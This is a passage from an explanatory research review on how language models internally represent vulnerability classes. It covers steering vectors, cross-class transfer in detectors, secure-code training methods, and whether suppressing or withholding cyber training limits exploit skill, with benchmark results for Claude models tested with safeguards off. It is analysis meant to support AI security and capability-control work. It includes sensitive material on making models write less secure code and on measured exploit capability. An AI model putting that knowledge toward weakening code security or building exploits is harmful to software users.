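They also found that in Llama 3.1 8B, secure and insecure code separated clearly at around layer 15 of 32, while clusters for different kinds of flaw, including memory errors and poor input validation, became distinct only around layers 20 to 25. This hints at how shared and specific structure could coexist. The model may first represent whether code is insecure and later represent the kind of flaw, though the later clusters could also reflect the subject of the program, as with the class probes.

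*Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) comes closest to a test of a shared cause. In it, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues studied ten mistakes that programmers make with cryptographic functions, such as using a predictable key or an outdated algorithm. They had a language model write 48,000 pairs of programs in four programming languages. The two programs in a pair do the same job and differ only in one cryptographic choice, which makes them a much cleaner comparison than repairs from real projects. Subtracting a model's activity on the flawed program from its activity on the secure one gives what they call a repair vector.

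Across five models, repair vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.69 for the same mistake in different languages, but 0.10 to 0.13 for different mistakes in the same language. The models therefore represent these repairs mainly by type of mistake, though repairs for different types have a little in common.

A small common part can still add up. Suppose that n mistakes each have a repair vector of length 1, and that any two of the vectors have a cosine similarity of c. Averaging all n gives a direction whose similarity to the vector for a further mistake, one left out of the average, is

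similarity = n × c ÷ √(n + n × (n − 1) × c)

With nine mistakes and c = 0.11, this comes to about 0.24, more than twice the similarity between any two mistakes, because averaging keeps the part they share and largely cancels the unrelated parts. If c were 0, the result would be 0. The test has to leave one mistake out of the average because the average of ten completely unrelated vectors would still have a similarity of 0.32 to each of them.

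Lu and colleagues used a refined version of this average. They scaled the repair vectors to equal length, since some were over 14 times as long as others, and found the main direction that most of the mistakes shared. They then added this direction to each model's activity as it wrote new programs. They also repeated the experiment with a direction calculated without the mistake being tested.

| Model | Secure programs, no steering | Gain, all ten mistakes used | Gain, tested mistake left out | Share of gain kept |
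|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 15.0 points | 13.2 points | 88% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% | 10.4 points | 8.3 points | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.2% | 10.8 points | 10.2 points | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 64.2% | 5.3 points | 3.9 points | 73% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite | 61.9% | 6.9 points | 6.5 points | 95% |

Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on including the mistake being tested. This is evidence of a shared cause, because changing the model's activity changed the programs it wrote. The gains with the mistake left out were smaller, between 1.6 and 8.6 points, when the researchers counted only programs that were also structurally valid. On that measure, the shared direction did better than directions made for one mistake in one language, perhaps because averaging over 12,000 examples removes noise that remains with 300.

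The ten mistakes are closely related, though. Four of the repairs replace a fixed or predictable value with a properly random one, two replace an outdated hash function, and another two replace a small number with a larger one. For eight of the ten, leaving out the tested mistake still left at least one very similar repair in the calculation. A harder test would leave out the whole group of similar repairs, or take a direction from cryptographic mistakes and try it on buffer overflows. The result shows transfer between neighbouring classes, but cryptographic misuse belongs to neither the memory-safety family nor the injection family, so it is unclear how far the transfer extends.

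Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also used to study refusal, offer another way to look for a shared cause. *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* (2026) describes a method that identifies internal representations behind vulnerable code and intervenes when the model is about to use them. A direct test of whether two weakness classes share a feature would be to find the feature using one class, switch it off, and count the flaws of the other class.

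### From recognising flaws to exploiting them

These experiments involved reading code or writing ordinary programs, and none asked a model to build an exploit. Recognising that one version of a program is riskier than another may help a model find vulnerabilities, but an exploit developer also has to work out how to reach the flaw, control what happens next and get past the system's defences. Those steps might draw on general programming skill that has little to do with the vulnerability direction. They also differ between families, since an attack on a buffer depends on memory layout and an SQL injection depends on query grammar.

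The steering results suggest that developers should be careful about suppressing whatever the families share. When Lu and colleagues reversed the shared direction, all five models wrote less secure code. In Llama, the proportion of secure programs fell from 62% to 33%. Weakening a model's sense of what makes code risky might similarly cause it to make more security mistakes in ordinary work. An attacker could still ask that model to exploit a flaw that someone else had found.

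It is also unknown whether stronger models have the same structure. Melo and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries as a reason to study how models represent vulnerabilities, but their largest model has 15 billion parameters and they make no claims about larger ones. As with unlearning, testing how weakening a direction affects exploit development would require access to a model that can already write exploits. A researcher could weaken a direction learned from one class and measure how often the model still built working exploits for the others.

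## Does learning to detect some weakness classes help with others?

Researchers can also estimate how much weakness classes have in common by training a model to find some classes and testing it on others that were kept entirely out of the training data. This is called a held-out-class design. If training on buffer overflows makes a model better at spotting SQL injection, the two skills probably share something.

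A detector reads a program and decides whether to flag it as vulnerable. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe programs it flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really are vulnerable. Many papers combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

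### Reasoning and memorised patterns

The most encouraging result comes from Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*. They had two large models write step-by-step analyses of vulnerable and safe programs, discarded those that reached a wrong answer, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce similar ones. The training data covered 18 weakness classes in Python and 31 in C and C++. The test added six unseen classes in Python and 14 in C and C++.

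They compared this model with one that learned to give the answer without any reasoning and one that learned from the raw analyses, including the wrong ones. The table gives F1 scores.

| Version | Python, all classes | Python, unseen classes | C, all classes | C, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| No reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 |
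| Unfiltered reasoning | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 |

The full version did about as well on unseen classes as on the whole test. The version without reasoning scored higher overall, but on unseen classes its score was 37.6% lower in Python and 12.9% lower in C. Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model apply general security principles, while a model trained only on answers tends to memorise patterns. For example, it might learn that a certain function name usually goes with a certain flaw, which doesn't help with a new kind of flaw. Working out who controls an input, and whether the program checks it, could help with many kinds of flaw.

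The quality of the analyses seems to have mattered at least as much as their presence, though. The version trained on unfiltered reasoning also did worse on unseen classes, and in C its score fell by 36.9%, far more than the score of the version with no reasoning. The overall scores are puzzling, because elsewhere in the paper Nie and colleagues report that the full version beat the one without reasoning.

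The Python result is based on few programs. The test has 71 vulnerable Python programs in 24 classes, so the six unseen classes would contain about 18 if the programs were spread evenly. The C test is much larger, and the version without reasoning fell by less on it.

"Unseen" also means only that a class was not in this round of training. The underlying model's earlier training data presumably covered many of the classes, and the new training may have taught it to use that knowledge. Some classes are also very similar. The training data treated path traversal and its subtype relative path traversal as separate classes, and an unseen class could be just as close to a trained one.

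The unseen classes may be easier or harder than the others. In C, the full version scored higher on them than on the whole test, which suggests they are easier there. *It Only Gets Worse* (2025) found that detectors perform unevenly even across the classes they are supposed to cover. A fairer comparison would be to train a second model with the unseen classes included and test both models on those classes.

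### When more alarms look like transfer

The results for unseen classes don't include false-positive rates, and F1 can rise just because a detector flags more programs as vulnerable. The next table uses invented numbers for a test on 100 vulnerable and 100 safe programs from a class absent from training.

| Invented example | Vulnerable flagged | Safe flagged | Precision | F1 | Recall minus false-positive rate |
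|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 10 | 67% | 0.31 | 10 points |
| After, lower threshold | 90 | 80 | 53% | 0.67 | 10 points |
| After, real transfer | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.90 | 80 points |

We can think of a detector as giving each program a risk score and flagging those above a threshold. In the second row, the threshold is lower after training, so the detector flags more vulnerable programs and more safe ones, but it is no better at telling them apart. Recall has risen from 20% to 90% and F1 has more than doubled, which would look like excellent transfer to anyone who didn't check how many safe programs were flagged.

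Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in a real experiment, reported in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 3,100 C and C++ examples and tested it on 2,740 Java programs. Five of the 11 weakness classes in the test had no training examples.

| Untrained class | Recall, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after | Difference, before and after |
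|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 99.3% → 99.3% | 99.1% → 93.5% | 0.2 → 5.8 points |
| Cross-site scripting | 88.2% → 93.1% | 76.6% → 90.9% | 11.6 → 2.2 points |
| Trust boundary violation | 25.3% → 92.8% | 25.6% → 88.4% | −0.3 → 4.4 points |
| Insecure cookie | 8.3% → 97.2% | 0% → 80.7% | 8.3 → 16.5 points |
| XPath injection | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 0 → 0 points |

The problem is clearest in the insecure-cookie class. The model was trained on no examples of this class, but its F1 on it rose from 0.154 to 0.729. Meanwhile, it went from flagging none of the safe programs to flagging four-fifths of them. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to a lower threshold for flagging programs. With more training, the model eventually flagged every program in the test, yet its overall F1 was still slightly higher than before training.

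The researchers suspect that the model had memorised superficial features of C code, such as function names, and treated anything similar in Java as a warning sign. To test this, they gave the trained model the same Java programs as syntax trees, which set out a program's grammatical structure. About 37% of the false alarms disappeared, which means many of them depended on how the code was presented. The model also missed more real flaws in this format.

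This experiment can't rule out transfer between classes, because the programming language also changed and the model had learned little that could have transferred. Even on the six classes with training examples, the difference between recall and the false-positive rate narrowed for two and widened only modestly for the rest.

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, studied only C code. They trained three open models on five datasets and tested them on 834 samples from the Linux kernel, half vulnerable and half repaired. Training changed detection by similar amounts whether or not the dataset had covered the weakness class. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose almost equally on covered and uncovered classes, mainly because it had often declined to give a verdict before training and usually gave one afterwards. The other two models got worse on both.

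The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how far training can move a model's threshold for flagging code as vulnerable. Before training, it flagged 31% of the vulnerable samples in the older part of the test and correctly passed 68% of the repaired ones. After training on one dataset, it flagged 90% and passed 7%. After training on another, it flagged 1% and passed 98%. Its accuracy was close to 50%, the chance level, in all three cases.

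When models had to name the exact weakness class, however, training on a dataset with labels for only five classes raised the share of correct answers by 27 to 33 percentage points within those classes, with no gain outside them. Only 15 samples in the older part of the test belonged to the five classes, so the increase amounts to four or five more correct answers per model. The pattern may still help explain the VulnLLM-R result. Nie and colleagues describe their test as identifying the correct class, so a model that had learned only the class names in its training data could lose marks on an unseen class even when it noticed the flaw.

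### Specialist and general detectors

In *From Generalist to Specialist*, Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at which classes share a detection skill. They trained five specialist detectors, each on a single weakness class, and ran all five on a test containing many classes. The table shows the share of each kind of program that each specialist flagged. Three of the figures are upper limits because the paper lists only the ten classes that each specialist flagged most often.

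| Trained on | Out-of-bounds reads | Out-of-bounds writes | General buffer errors | Input validation | Use after free | Safe programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds reads | 91% | 39% | 38% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| Out-of-bounds writes | 63% | 91% | 67% | 46% | at most 18% | 26% |
| General buffer errors | 25% | 35% | 86% | 38% | at most 15% | 16% |
| Input validation | 40% | 33% | 36% | 76% | 14% | 13% |
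| Use after free | 18% | at most 10% | 22% | 18% | 84% | 15% |

The last column shows each detector's false alarm rate, which makes a threshold effect easy to spot. The specialist in out-of-bounds reads flagged 39% of out-of-bounds writes but only 15% of safe programs, which suggests some of its skill transferred. The specialist in writes did even better on reads. But none of the other four specialists flagged use-after-free flaws much more often than safe programs. In these flaws, a program keeps using memory it has already released. Both kinds are memory-safety flaws, but use-after-free flaws depend on the order of events, while out-of-bounds flaws depend on sizes and positions.

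Transfer therefore seems to have occurred within the narrower group of bounds errors, not across the whole family. Some of the overlap may come from loose labels, since the general buffer class contains both reads and writes, and "input validation" can describe many mistakes. Al Atiiq and colleagues also split their data at random, so code from the same project could appear in both training and testing. But a detector that had only learned to recognise bug-prone projects would probably have flagged use-after-free flaws as well. None of the five specialists was trained on an injection class, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer between families.

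A general detector trained on all five classes had a lower F1 than the specialist in four of them and a slightly higher one in the fifth, input validation. On out-of-bounds reads, it found 136 of 150 flaws and the specialist found 137, but it raised 45 false alarms and the specialist raised 22. If training on other classes helped much, the general detector should have had an advantage, since it trained on far more vulnerable programs. It did have the highest F1 on the mixed test, at 0.234 compared with 0.120 to 0.189 for the specialists, because it recognised many more kinds of flaw. All six detectors used a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a larger one might make better use of training on several classes.

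### New classes or new data?

A detector can fail on an unseen class because the class is new to it or because the programs come from a different dataset. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) measured how much a change of dataset can matter in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*. They trained the model UniXcoder on BigVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities. Its accuracy was 77.6% on BigVul programs held out of training, but 51.9% on a new benchmark covering 25 classes, where guessing would score 50%.

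Accuracy rose to only 55.2% when the model was tested on just the benchmark's C and C++ programs, so the other programming languages can't explain most of the fall. Unfamiliar classes can't either, because the model scored no higher than 61% on any class in the benchmark, even though it had trained on many memory-safety flaws, which BigVul largely consists of. Li, Bui and colleagues blame poor data. They cite an earlier estimate that only a quarter of BigVul's samples are valid vulnerability fixes, and a model can score well on such data by learning quirks of the dataset.

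Training the same model on a cleaner collection raised its accuracy on the benchmark to 76.7%. It still scored only 60% on hard-coded credentials, such as passwords written into a program. The merged datasets contained just 21 examples of that class, and thousands of examples of other flaws evidently hadn't made up for the shortage. Adding 100 artificial examples of each class raised the score on hard-coded credentials to 83%. But the same method had also generated many of that class's test programs, so the model may have partly learned the generator's style.

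Skills can also carry over to new projects but not to new classes. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extracts written safety rules from past repairs and shows a model the relevant ones when it examines new code. One rule, taken from a repair to the libgadu library, requires a program to check that a server's certificate matches the server's name. With that rule, the model detected the same missing check in an unrelated program.

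A clean test of transfer between classes would therefore change only the class and keep the source of the programs, the language and the quality of the labels the same. VulnLLM-R comes fairly close within each language, since its seen and unseen classes come from the same group of datasets. Its Java result, an F1 of 0.870 without any Java training, is harder to interpret because the Java programs come from Juliet, a synthetic test suite whose C and C++ version was in the training data. The model may have recognised familiar templates.

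### Why suppression may not follow the same path

Even strong transfer in learning would not show that suppressing one class suppresses another. Training on out-of-bounds writes might help a model detect SQL injection by making it better at following an input through a program. But unlearning can hide facts about one weakness while leaving a general skill like that intact, so the model might still detect SQL injection as well as before.

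The model's starting point is also different. In a held-out-class experiment, the model gets no new examples of the second class, so any improvement on it has to come from training on the first. By the time a developer tries to suppress one class, the model has usually learned about both, each from its own examples. Suppressing the first could therefore leave the model's knowledge of the second intact, even if learning the first would have made the second easier to learn.

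The earlier unlearning experiments support this distinction. In a small model, unlearning suppressed multiplication but not addition, although addition helps people learn multiplication. Unlearning also linked biology and computer security, so that retraining on one restored the other, although texts about one teach almost nothing about the other. How far suppression spreads may depend more on the method and the retain set than on how much one skill helps a model learn another.

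## Does training against one kind of insecure code reduce other kinds?

Some experiments in training models to write safer code closely resemble suppressing an exploit class. Researchers train a model against some kinds of vulnerability, such as SQL injection, and then count other kinds, such as out-of-bounds writes, in the programs it writes to see how far the effect spreads. Small open models suit this experiment because they often write vulnerable code, even if they can't develop exploits.

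### Training on pairs of programs

SVEN, an early method, steers a model with a prefix, a short block of trained numbers that the model processes before the user's code, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) trained one prefix to steer the model towards secure code and another to steer it towards vulnerable code. They used 803 pairs of programs, before and after a security fix, from nine weakness classes that include SQL injection and out-of-bounds reads and writes. They then scanned programs the model wrote with CodeQL, which looks for known patterns of flaw without running the code. The table shows the share of programs from a 2.7-billion-parameter model that passed the scan.

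| Test | No prefix | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine trained classes | 59.1% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Four untrained classes | 53.4% | 77.1% | 44.7% |
| 13 other untrained classes | 49.1% | 57.3% | 44.8% |

The secure prefix transferred well to the group of four classes and much less to the group of 13. One of the four is MITRE's general class of buffer errors, the parent of two classes in the training data, so some of that transfer was between closely related classes. But the prefix also helped with unsafe deserialisation and hard-coded passwords, which are less closely related to the training data. On one task about file permissions, it made the code less secure by 19.9 points.

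SafeCoder, from 2024, changes the weights. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, mixed security examples into the ordinary training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The training raises the probability of the secure program in each pair and lowers that of the vulnerable one, using this loss for the vulnerable program:

loss = −Σ mₜ × log(1 − pₜ)

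Here pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the t-th piece of the vulnerable program, and mₜ is 1 where that piece differs from the secure version and 0 elsewhere. One pair differs only in the length of an encryption key, which is 1,024 bits in the vulnerable version and 2,048 in the secure one. The loss is about 2.3 if the model gives the weak length a probability of 90%, and about 0.1 if it gives it 10%. Training therefore makes the model less likely to write that number in that setting. There is no obvious reason why this would also teach the model to check a file name.

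The results fit that concern. The table compares instruction training with and without SafeCoder, again by the share of programs that passed CodeQL.

| Model | Trained classes | Untrained classes |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 62.9% → 92.1% | 61.4% → 57.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 66.6% → 91.2% | 49.3% → 50.4% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 69.9% → 90.9% | 63.3% → 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% → 89.6% | 57.7% → 67.4% |

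SafeCoder raised security by 21 to 29 points on the trained classes and by almost nothing on the untrained ones, except in Mistral. The SafeCoder paper concluded that the training doesn't generalise strongly across classes. But the test may have been harder than SVEN's. SafeCoder's training data already covered general buffer errors and unsafe deserialisation, where SVEN had generalised well, so the classes left for testing were probably less like the trained ones.

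### Teaching a model to look for flaws

Wang and colleagues designed SecPI, published in April 2026, for models that reason in writing before they answer. From a general programming dataset, a language model selected 1,327 Python problems whose careless solutions could be vulnerable. Wang and colleagues then instructed DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, to list the weaknesses that might apply to each problem, write working code, and check the code against the list. They trained other models on R1's reasoning and solutions but left out the instructions, so that the models would follow the same steps without being told to.

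After training, QwQ 32B retried the greeting task it had got wrong before, this time in C. It first calculated how much memory the greeting needed. It then went back to the task description, identified that a web page would display the result, and added code to make special characters harmless. Across CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program and attacks it, the share of QwQ's reasoning that mentioned security rose from 45.5% to 100%, and the share of relevant weaknesses it referred to by a specific term rose from 14.5% to 51.8%.

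To test transfer, the researchers trained QwQ on problems from either their injection group or their memory-safety group, and tested it on CWEval tasks from the other. They report the share of all programs that both work and resist attack (the correct-and-secure rate) and the share of working programs that resist attack (the secure-among-correct rate).

| Training and test | Gain, correct-and-secure | Gain, secure-among-correct |
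|---|---|---|
| Trained on injection, tested on memory safety | 8.9 points | 26.0 points |
| Trained on memory safety, tested on injection | 24.8 points | 39.3 points |

These are large gains for classes that the training problems did not cover. Wang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier training method for secure code had generalised strongly across categories of weakness. That is fair for SafeCoder, but SVEN had already transferred partially, gaining almost 24 points on four untrained classes.

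The published figures have two problems, and the paper's text and appendix resolve neither. The abstract gives the gain on memory safety as 9.9 points, while the table of results gives 8.9. This is probably a slip and makes little difference. The other problem is more serious, because the two measures are related:

correct-and-secure rate = share of programs that work × secure-among-correct rate

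The correct-and-secure rate can't exceed the secure-among-correct rate, because at most 100% of the code can work. But in the table's final scores, the correct-and-secure rate is higher on both memory safety (73.3% versus 51.3%) and injection (89.3% versus 68.8%).

One possible explanation is that someone swapped the final scores between the two rows but left the gains in the right place. QwQ would then have started at 42.4% correct-and-secure and 47.3% secure-among-correct on memory safety, which means the share of its programs that worked would have fallen from about 90% to 70% after training. On injection, that share would have fallen from 88% to 77%. These figures are close to those for the whole benchmark, where full SecPI training lowered the share from about 84% to 71%. If the gains were swapped too, fewer than half of QwQ's programs would have worked before training, which doesn't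 fit well with the whole-benchmark figures. The gains of 8.9 and 24.8 points are therefore probably right, but only a correction from the researchers could confirm this.

Even if the gains are right, they come from one model and part of a benchmark of about 120 tasks. If 30 of those tasks concerned memory safety, 8.9 points would be fewer than three tasks. Wang and colleagues also don't report how much each version improved on the group it was trained on, so we can't calculate what share of the improvement carried over.

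The groups were also less distinct than they look. All the training problems were in Python, where programmers rarely encounter buffer overflows. Among the weaknesses listed for the full training set, the most common memory-safety label was excessive memory allocation, so "memory-safety training" may have included very little about out-of-bounds writes. The researchers also sorted the problems by label but don't describe filtering R1's reasoning. In one example they give, R1 discusses a weakness and then dismisses it as irrelevant. Training only on injection problems could therefore still have included many discussions of memory-safety flaws.

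### A general habit of checking

SecPI most likely transferred because it taught QwQ to stop and look for flaws of any kind. Several of the researchers' other experiments support this. The table shows QwQ's scores on all of CWEval.

| Version of QwQ 32B | Correct-and-secure | Secure-among-correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Untrained, told to write securely | 54.1% | 66.1% |
| Untrained, given SecPI's instructions | 60.7% | 77.6% |
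| Trained on security-relevant problems | 62.2% | 87.5% |
| Trained on other realistic problems | 55.8% | 83.4% |
| Trained on competition puzzles | 45.9% | 65.0% |

SecPI's training raised QwQ's correct-and-secure rate by 14 points, and giving QwQ SecPI's instructions without the training raised it by 12.5. The instructions named no particular weakness, so QwQ must already have been able to avoid most of these flaws, but it didn't do so when given an ordinary request.

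The version trained on other realistic problems learned from R1's solutions to them. A language model had judged these problems irrelevant to security, but R1 still worked through its checks while solving them. This training raised the secure-among-correct rate by 25.9 points, almost the same as the 26.0-point gain on memory safety after injection training. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the match may be partly luck. But if problems about no particular weakness help about as much as problems about injection, the gain on memory safety is little evidence of a link between the two families. Competition puzzles helped much less, perhaps because they use no files, databases or web pages and so gave R1 nothing real to check.

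QwQ also learned less when the researchers told R1 which weaknesses applied to each problem and then trained QwQ on R1's reasoning. After this training, QwQ's code was much less secure than after normal SecPI training, even though the same hints had worked better than any other instructions on the untrained model. R1 had treated the named weaknesses as requirements to meet, so its reasoning contained little of the search for weaknesses that QwQ could imitate.

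The model also learned quickly, as expected for a habit of this kind. The first 437 examples raised the secure-among-correct rate by more than 20 points, and the remaining 900 or so added much less.

Models can improve on new classes without any training. In *RESCUE* (2025), Shi and Zhang used SafeCoder's examples to build a library of written guidelines and short pieces of secure code. When a model receives a programming task, their system adds the most relevant entries to the request. Shi and Zhang tested five models on 52 tasks from weakness classes in the library and 42 from classes outside it.

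| Model | Gain on classes in the library | Gain on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | +9.9 points | +0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | +20.2 points | +5.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | +8.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.0 points | +6.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +5.8 points | +4.3 points |

These are gains in the correct-and-secure rate. The average gain on classes outside the library was 3.9 points, or fewer than two of the 42 tasks, although all five models improved. Shi and Zhang suggest three reasons for this improvement: some classes resemble each other, as different kinds of buffer overflow do; much security advice applies to many classes; and the guidance may prompt a model to use knowledge from its original training. RESCUE doesn't change the weights, so its gains can't come from the model gaining or losing a skill.

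When *SEEK* (2026), a newer system, has no example for a weakness class, it uses MITRE's tree to find guidance from related classes. On 23 tasks from 13 such classes, its code was both correct and secure 85.2% of the time. This is a final score, so it isn't comparable with RESCUE's 3.9-point gain.

### When broken code looks secure

Part of the apparent transfer comes from changes in how often programs work. SVEN and SafeCoder measured security and correctness on separate tasks, so a program could count as secure without doing what the user wanted. The correct-and-secure rate, by contrast, rises if more programs work, even when the working ones are no safer.

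In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code. They then added the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracted 1.5 times the second copy's. This is close to literal suppression, since it subtracts a behaviour from the weights. They trained on nine classes of insecure code and tested six models on four other classes, where the share of code that was both correct and secure rose by 2.0 to 39.1 percentage points.

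Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had the largest gain in the share of programs that were both correct and secure, from 36.7% to 75.8%. Most of this gain came from writing more programs that worked. The share that worked almost doubled, from 41.7% to 80.8%, while the share of working programs that were secure rose only from 88.0% to 93.8%. If that second share had stayed at 88.0%, the extra working programs alone would have produced about 34 of the 39 points. In the 3B version, the correct-and-secure share rose by 18 points, but the share of working programs that were secure rose by only 0.1. Wang, Das and colleagues made these two models better at the tasks, but reduced the share of working programs with flaws by less than 6 points in each. SecPI had the opposite effect on QwQ, which wrote fewer working programs, but a much larger share of them were secure.

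*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that change only a small part of a model's weights. Six models were edited with examples from nine classes of insecure code and tested on 17 others. One method, UltraEdit, clearly improved security on the untrained classes in only two models, from 57.4% to 65.0% in DeepSeek-Coder and from 49.8% to 65.3% in CodeGen. Those were also the only two models whose scores fell on an ordinary programming test in its low-randomness setting, from 46.7% to 31.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 18.6% to 10.4% for CodeGen. The apparent transfer in these two models may be a result of their reduced coding ability, because CodeQL has less to flag in a program that does less.

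The training method can matter more than the classes of flaw it covers. In a broad test in *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), one model's code had 30 flaws before fine-tuning, 58 after ordinary fine-tuning on C and C++ code, and 26 after training with a method in which the model learned from its own mistakes.

### A safer habit is not a lost skill

SecPI reduced the security flaws in QwQ's code by training it to reason about them more. In one test, the trained model had to write a function that reads a file from a given folder. It recognized that someone could supply a file name that leads outside the folder, and it wrote code to block this. An attacker would need to recognize the same weakness. If anything, SecPI probably made QwQ more likely to spot weaknesses, whereas a developer who suppresses an exploit class wants the model to be less able to exploit them.

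The breadth of SecPI's effect is therefore weak evidence that suppressing one exploit class would suppress others. A habit can apply to every class even if the classes depend on completely separate skills. Refusal is a closer comparison, because it also changes what a model does without changing what it knows.

SVEN shows most clearly that a model can keep the ability to write vulnerable code after training against it. With the secure prefix, 92.3% of the model's programs passed the security scan on the trained classes, and with the other prefix, 36.8% did. The weights were identical in both cases, so the secure prefix had not removed that ability. Neither SVEN nor SecPI tested whether the model could still find or exploit the flaws it had learned to avoid.

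SecPI's results also support the concern that suppression could make a model's own code less secure. The instructions helped the untrained QwQ because it already knew what the flaws looked like and how to prevent them. A model that had forgotten SQL injection might go through the same checks and miss it. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same instructions before and after unlearning. If the instructions stopped preventing SQL injection but still prevented out-of-bounds writes, the unlearning would have affected one family and not the other, but the model would have lost a defensive skill.

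## What happens when developers leave cyber tasks out of training?

The methods described so far change a model that has already learned about security. A developer can also act earlier, before the model becomes good at exploiting software.

A developer can try to reduce a model's cyber skill during training, as Anthropic did in some form with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. A milder option is to give the model no practice at cyber tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or building an exploit, while it practises ordinary programming. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Claude Opus 5 in July. A developer can also remove most or all material about cyber tasks from the pretraining data, the text and code from which a model first learns.

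A model that never practises cyber tasks can still learn a lot about exploits. Opus 5 learned partly from public web pages, and its knowledge runs to May 2026, so it has probably read guides to exploitation and many reports of real vulnerabilities. Anthropic filtered this material in several ways but doesn't report removing text about security. Opus 5 has also had a lot of practice repairing software, but it hasn't practised exploiting it.

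In its announcement of Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, but in the system card it writes only that it "did not deliberately train" the model on them. Under the second wording, some cyber tasks could have been included by accident, for instance among programming exercises that involve repairing a security flaw.

### The experiment with Opus 4.7

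When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which presumably means reducing them more than other capabilities. It didn't explain what the efforts were, which cyber skills they targeted, or whether they worked. The following month, Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 on several cyber tests, but its account of those tests didn't mention the experiment.

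The scores of successive models allow a rough check. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in an open-source project from a general description. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 67% of them, according to *Section 3*, a page of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, and Opus 4.7 succeeded on 73.1%. A companion page, *Firefox 147*, reports that Opus 4.6 made at least some progress in 15.2% of attempts on a test of Firefox exploits. Opus 4.7 later did so in 35.2%. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged the two models' cyber skills to be similar overall.

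So cyber skill probably didn't fall between the two models. The experiment may still have worked as Anthropic intended, because Opus 4.7 was a much better programmer than Opus 4.6 and might otherwise have improved more at cyber tasks. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the experiment, but its announcement and later tests included no such comparison. The outside classifiers had a much clearer effect, cutting Opus 4.7's CyberGym score from 73.1% to 7.1%.

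### Three models with the safeguards off

Anthropic has published much more about the two models that it didn't train on cyber tasks. It also tested both alongside Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model that it offers only to selected users. It turned the safeguards off for these tests, so the scores reflect what the models can do when classifiers aren't blocking them.

In OSS-Fuzz, an internal test named after a Google project, the model receives about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. It has to find a flaw without hints about where to look, then get as far as it can towards an exploit. The lowest passing grade is for a crash caused by a memory-safety flaw, and the highest is for controlling which instructions the program runs.

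The Firefox test gives the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in an old version of the browser. The model has to turn one into a working exploit, with some of the browser's normal defences missing. Because the crashes come with the task, the test doesn't measure how well the model finds vulnerabilities.

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the fix for each flaw and has to build an exploit, and the test records which of 16 intermediate abilities it achieves. This test doesn't measure whether the model can find flaws either.

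The last column of the table shows how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 Opus 5 covered:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with some success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox, attempts with some success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
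| Firefox, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |

### Exploit skill without exploit practice

Leaving cyber tasks out of training didn't keep exploit development at a low level. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 two months apart and trained neither on cyber tasks. Yet Opus 5 built six times as many complete exploits as Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test, and 99 in ExploitBench compared with two for Opus 4.8.

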